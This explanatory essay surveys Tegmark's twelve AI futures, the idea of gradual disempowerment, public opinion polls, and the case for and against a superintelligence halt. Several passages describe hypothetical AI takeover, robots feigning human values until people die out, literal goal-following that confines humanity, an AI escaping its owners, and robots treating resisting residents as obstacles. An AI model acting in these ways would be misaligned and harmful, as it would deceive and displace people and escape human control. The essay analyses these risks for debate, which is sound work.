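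The AI's final goal could also be worthless. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the deliberately silly example of a superintelligence that turns everything into paper clips. Tegmark adapts another example from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which people receive a computer program by radio from an alien civilization and run it. The program takes over, and the last people die believing that it must be doing something magnificent, but it is only rebuilding the Solar System as enormous antennas to send the same message on to other civilizations.

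In the descendants future, everyone gets an adorable robot child who seems to adopt their values, while a one-child policy gradually phases people out. A caller compared AI to humanity's offspring in Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), a radio interview broadcast four days before the podcast episode. Tegmark liked the comparison but added that nobody would be proud of a child who turned out like Hitler.

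Parents could not easily tell whether the robots really shared their values, because robots with almost any goal could act lovingly until the last person died. Tegmark argues that over billions of years this future differs from conquest only in how the machines treat the last human generations. That goes too far, because machines that really kept human values would build something much better than a universe of paper clips, although no human would be alive to see which they built.

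In the zookeeper future, an AI keeps a few people for much the same reason that humans keep pandas. Tegmark points out that zoos exist to please visitors more than animals, so people shouldn't expect especially good lives there. A badly worded goal could also lead to this future. An AI told to keep at least a billion people safe and happy might take that literally, like the car in the airport example, and confine a billion people with drugs and virtual reality while using the rest of the planet for something else.

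### Stopping before superintelligence

In the 1984 scenario, a surveillance state uses AI, but nothing close to superintelligence. Tegmark argues that the world could give up a range of technologies only under a global totalitarian state. Otherwise, any country that kept developing them would eventually become strong enough to dominate the rest, as Britain did when it defeated China in the First Opium War. Modern surveillance would make such a state far more durable than earlier ones. A former officer of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recalled that his department could listen to only forty phones at a time. In Tegmark's version, nobody is especially powerful, and people make one another follow rules that no one can change.

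The argument is weaker for a ban on one technology. Tegmark told Science Friday that countries had already agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons, and he wanted a similar treaty for autonomous weapons. A ban on superintelligence alone would require less surveillance than the 1984 scenario if inspectors could easily detect attempts to build it, but enforcement would have to be much more intrusive if a small group could build it in secret.

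Reversion is far more violent, although the chapter's summary makes it sound gentler by comparing it to Amish life. After a propaganda campaign about the joys of farming, an engineered pandemic reduces the population to about 100 million, which would have meant killing nearly 99 of every 100 people alive in 2017. The disease targets everyone who understands science or technology. Robots then demolish the cities, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus. This gains humanity a little over a thousand years, after which people may reinvent what they lost or die in a disaster they can no longer prevent.

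Self-destruction needs no new technology. Tegmark doubts that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war is as low as one in a thousand. Even if it were, the chance of getting through 10,000 years without one would be about 0.005 per cent (0.999 to the power of 10,000). This assumes a constant risk, and most scientists think a nuclear war would leave survivors. Tegmark also imagines two superpowers with swarms of small drones that spare only people wearing their own side's electronic tag. If both swarms attacked, everyone would die because nobody would wear both tags.

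### Which futures could last

Several of the futures could turn into others. An egalitarian utopia could produce a superintelligence and become almost any of the rest. An enslaved god could escape, or its owners could destroy themselves with what it gave them. In the libertarian utopia, one AI might take over from the others. The benevolent dictatorship and the gatekeeper's world look more stable, because each has a superintelligence that blocks any rival. If the makers had got the AI's goals wrong, blocking rivals would also make the mistake very hard to correct.

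Tegmark presents the twelve futures as possibilities and doesn't assign them probabilities. In six of them, people live on in fairly good conditions, at least for a while, but this doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. The number of futures depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, for example, maps 26.

Reviewers responded to different parts of this range. In Nature, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly" with the book's premise. He found the idea that present decisions could determine whether life spreads through the universe "both seductive and overwhelming". Harari's review in the Guardian praised the book as a map, but its headline was about people ignoring an AI apocalypse. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* described the book as mostly about ways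 a superintelligence might be "horrible to us".

Chapter 5 of *Life 3.0* begins with six futures in which people survive and often live well. In his interview for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark said that people need positive futures to aim for.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power, a possibility that fits none of the twelve futures neatly. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because human work keeps them running. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, most national income would no longer go to workers.

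Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose out to those that let AI decide. A government that taxed AI profits would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that profited from AI could use some of those profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Culture could change too, as AI companions and AI-made entertainment shaped what people believed and wanted.

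In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI systems compete with them for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. The closest match among Tegmark's twelve futures is the libertarian utopia, where high land prices support landowners. In the worse outcome, high land prices would drive out everyone who rents. The utopia starts with secure human property rights, but a slow loss of influence could weaken them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

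The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all important work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes the more hopeful case that markets and democratic institutions can be adapted to work well even in the far future. Tegmark's list has no such future. His libertarian utopia has markets but no public services, and his egalitarian utopia has a guaranteed income but no property. A mixture of the two would resemble what many rich countries have now. It could last only if governments kept sharing wealth with citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would.

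## Which future do people want, and which does Tegmark now argue for?

Tegmark described the twelve futures largely without recommending any. He wanted readers to choose the one they would like and try to bring it about, because asking only what will happen treats the future as already fixed. Frank Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the Wall Street Journal, called this "quite noble, if a tad naive". The exercise seemed to him divorced from reality because Tegmark neither refuted nor championed most of the futures. Rose also disliked the website where readers could join the debate, because it was full of promotional material for the book.

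Rose didn't explain what was naive about the request. One obvious problem is that a handful of companies decide which AI systems to build, and they don't have to care which future a reader prefers.

In an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Keiran Harris's *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...* (2022), Tegmark defended asking which future people want. When students ask him for career advice, he first asks what future they are excited about. He thinks a student who could talk only about getting cancer or being hit by a bus would end up anxious and without a plan, and that a society whose films about the future are nearly all dystopian makes the same mistake. He also said that knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to say what makes people happy.

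Unlike a student, who can act on the answer alone, humanity would first have to agree on one. The question is still worth asking, because otherwise the companies' plans become the default. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, criticised his own industry for portraying superintelligence as inevitable, which he called "lazy thinking" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Meta has said it intends to build superintelligence.

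### What the book's readers wanted

The Future of Life Institute ran an online survey alongside the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people who took it. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it if it arrives, and whether their own AI helper should be conscious. They also said what a future civilization should strive for, whether life should spread into space, and which of the twelve societies they liked best. According to the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), the survey drew more than 50,000 people that year, though some may have come only to look at the results.

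The institute published those results as charts, with no percentages in the accompanying text. Tegmark described the general pattern in a 2018 TED talk, citing a recent opinion poll that was almost certainly this survey. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he said that most people wanted superintelligence. Respondents agreed most strongly that life should spread into space, and much less about who should be in charge. He was amused that some wanted only machines in charge. He said there was "total disagreement" about the role of humans.

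The respondents chose to take the survey. Kumar (2017), in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, promoted the book and Tegmark's appearance on Harris's podcast, and invited the institute's subscribers to take the survey. People who follow the institute, the book or the podcast probably differ from the public. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found more support for developing AI among Americans who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology.

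The survey's size doesn't solve this problem. A random sample of 14,866 people would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance differences between the sample and the public. Suppose 40 per cent of the public want superintelligence, and they are twice as likely as everyone else to take the survey. About 57 per cent of respondents would then say they want it, however many people answered.

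The survey is better evidence of disagreement. Most respondents had sought out the same book and institute but still couldn't agree on who should be in charge, so the wider public is unlikely to agree more easily.

### What American adults said in 2025

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the respondents as randomly selected, through text messages and an online panel, and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. The pollsters weighted the answers to match the national population.

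Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to what Tegmark calls superintelligence. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

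Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Sixteen per cent were content with normal business development or wanted it as quickly as possible, and another 16 per cent fell in between. The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

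In separate questions, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 12 per cent opposed it, while 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. These figures are weaker evidence because respondents could support several approaches at once. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular option, so some of them must have supported both.

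Two-thirds of respondents thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many thought human extinction was a good reason not to. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about current AI, 72 per cent wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it is safe, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development.

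The institute campaigns for regulation, and three days after publishing the poll results it used them to support a call for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that only 5 per cent support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Tegmark went further in the press release for the call, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64 per cent is a fairer summary, because Tegmark's figure counts everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible", including the undecided and the roughly 11 per cent who were happy with normal business development.

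Polls by other organisations also show caution, but the numbers depend on the question. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and estimated that 51 per cent of the public supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. YouGov had found more support, possibly because its wording was less neutral. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) covers 2,519 adults who answered in October 2025, days after the institute's poll, and reports that people see both risks and benefits. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which is much easier to support than a ban.

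Tegmark's institute put different questions to different kinds of people in its 2017 and 2025 surveys, so the results don't show that people turned against superintelligence between those years. Someone who wanted superintelligence in 2017 could, without contradiction, have said in 2025 that developers should wait until it is safe. The 2025 questions were about whether and how to build it, and hardly covered what kind of society should follow. When respondents were asked who should decide about its development, international scientific organisations and government regulators came near the top, ahead of the companies.

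### From steering to stopping

In the 2018 talk Tegmark did name a future he liked, in which nobody enslaves AGI and it treats people well because it shares their values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this idea "friendly AI". To get there, Tegmark asked for more safety research and a ban on autonomous weapons. He opposed giving up on technology, because without much more advanced tools, humanity would eventually be killed by an asteroid or a supervolcano.

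By July 2022 Tegmark was gloomier. He told Wiblin that AI had developed in the way he had hoped to avoid, through enormous systems that work well although nobody understands how. He had wanted progress to be harder, to leave more time for safety research. He also found it hard to imagine humanity pausing to work out how to make such systems safe.

Less than a year later he helped organise a public request to do just that. The institute's open letter of 2023 called for a six-month pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and received over 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The pause never happened, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*.

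Tegmark discussed the letter in April 2025 with the journalist Robert Wright, in *How to Not Lose Control of AI*. By then he was describing AI more as a species than as a technology, and he considered loss of control the biggest risk.

The next call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, had no time limit. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon among the first supporters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute wants companies to build controllable tools for particular problems in areas such as health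 and energy instead.

In February 2026 Tegmark called on lawmakers to set legal safety limits, so that people's safety and rights would not depend on "a company's internal policy". In October he again discussed AI as a new species in an interview with the physicist Brian Keating, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026). He said that a species is something that can keep its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can copy itself. This is nearly his 2017 definition of life, but he now uses it to ask why people would agree to stop being in charge of the Earth. He imagines robots that want to cover California with data centres. If residents resisted the demolition of their homes, the robots could treat them as an obstacle and call their own response self-defence.

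His account of the danger has barely changed. The robots in California don't hate anyone, just as the dam builder in the book doesn't hate ants. His remedy has changed, though. In 2017 and 2018 he mainly wanted safety research to keep pace with AI. Since 2025 he has wanted the law to hold back the most powerful AI until the research is done, which puts the burden of proof on the companies. He blames competition more than individuals. Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that he described Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as prisoners of the same race.

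### The case against a halt

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued against a ban in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Ball said in an interview with Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, and he regards AI-assisted work on biological weapons as a real threat. But he thinks a democratic government should react to what people want, not act ahead of them.

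Tegmark's answer in his TED talk was that reacting works only when people survive the mistake. People invented the fire extinguisher after fires and the seat belt after crashes, but they might not survive a first mistake with AGI. Ball's principle doesn't clearly favour his own side either, because a reactive government would have a reason to impose a ban if most voters came to demand one and kept demanding it.

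Enforcement is a more serious problem. A country that stopped alone might fall behind, and the notes to *Superintelligence*, another release of the debate by The Cognitive Revolution, list the risks of a unilateral ban among its subjects. Amadori and colleagues, some of whom work for the campaign group ControlAI, describe a "dominance doctrine" that makes this worse. It holds that AI that speeds up AI research would turn a small lead into an overwhelming military advantage. Any government that believed this would want to race and would suspect its rivals of cheating on a treaty. Tegmark's example of the First Opium War in the book supports the same worry.

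The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Tegmark doubts this, and if he is right, whoever builds it first would suffer along with everyone else, so even a selfish government has a reason to stop. Wang, whose company is in the race, also finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling something a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A treaty would still require governments to share that doubt and inspectors to be able to find secret projects. Leading models currently need large data centres, which are hard to hide, but more efficient methods would make inspection harder.

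A successful halt would also do harm, because superintelligence might cure diseases that tools can't, and people would die of them during the delay. Tegmark's side replies that controllable tools can deliver much of the benefit. Nobody knows how much of it they would deliver.

According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a summary of the debate, he also compares superintelligence with medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and restaurants, all of which must meet safety standards before the public uses them. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a company may develop a drug and test it on volunteers before it asks for approval to sell it, whereas the statement would prohibit development itself. Nuclear reactors are a closer comparison, since a builder generally needs a licence before construction starts. But engineers know how to judge a reactor design, and scientists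 have no comparable test for a superintelligence, so until they do, requiring a licence would have the same effect as a ban.

### Would a halt lead to any of the twelve futures?

None of the twelve futures matches a halt that countries negotiate and can later lift. The 1984 future has the most similar rules, but its ban is permanent, while the statement sets conditions for ending the halt. The difference could shrink in practice, because the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how much public support is enough. A government that wanted to keep the ban could always say the conditions hadn't been met.

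Reversion and the proposal have little in common except the absence of superintelligence. The signatories want new medicines and better AI tools. Tegmark's remark about asteroids suggests he would reject reversion even if it began without any deaths.

Life during a successful halt might look most like the egalitarian utopia, where people have advanced machines and remain in charge. A treaty would also supply the rule against superintelligence that this society lacks. But a halt would not regulate property or income. A country could obey it and still let a few owners of AI tools grow enormously rich, or let most people lose their jobs to systems less capable than superintelligence. A halt also would not prevent the nuclear war in the self-destruction scenario.

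The twelve futures describe what the world might be like over thousands of years, whereas the statement covers a period of waiting. In 2018, Tegmark hoped for an AI that shares human values and that nobody enslaves. It is now less clear what should come after the wait. If "controllably" in the statement means that people must be able to control the finished AI, the first superintelligence the signatories would allow looks more like the enslaved god, and it raises the same questions about who its masters are and whether it suffers. But the word may refer only to how the AI is developed, and then friendly AI would still be possible.
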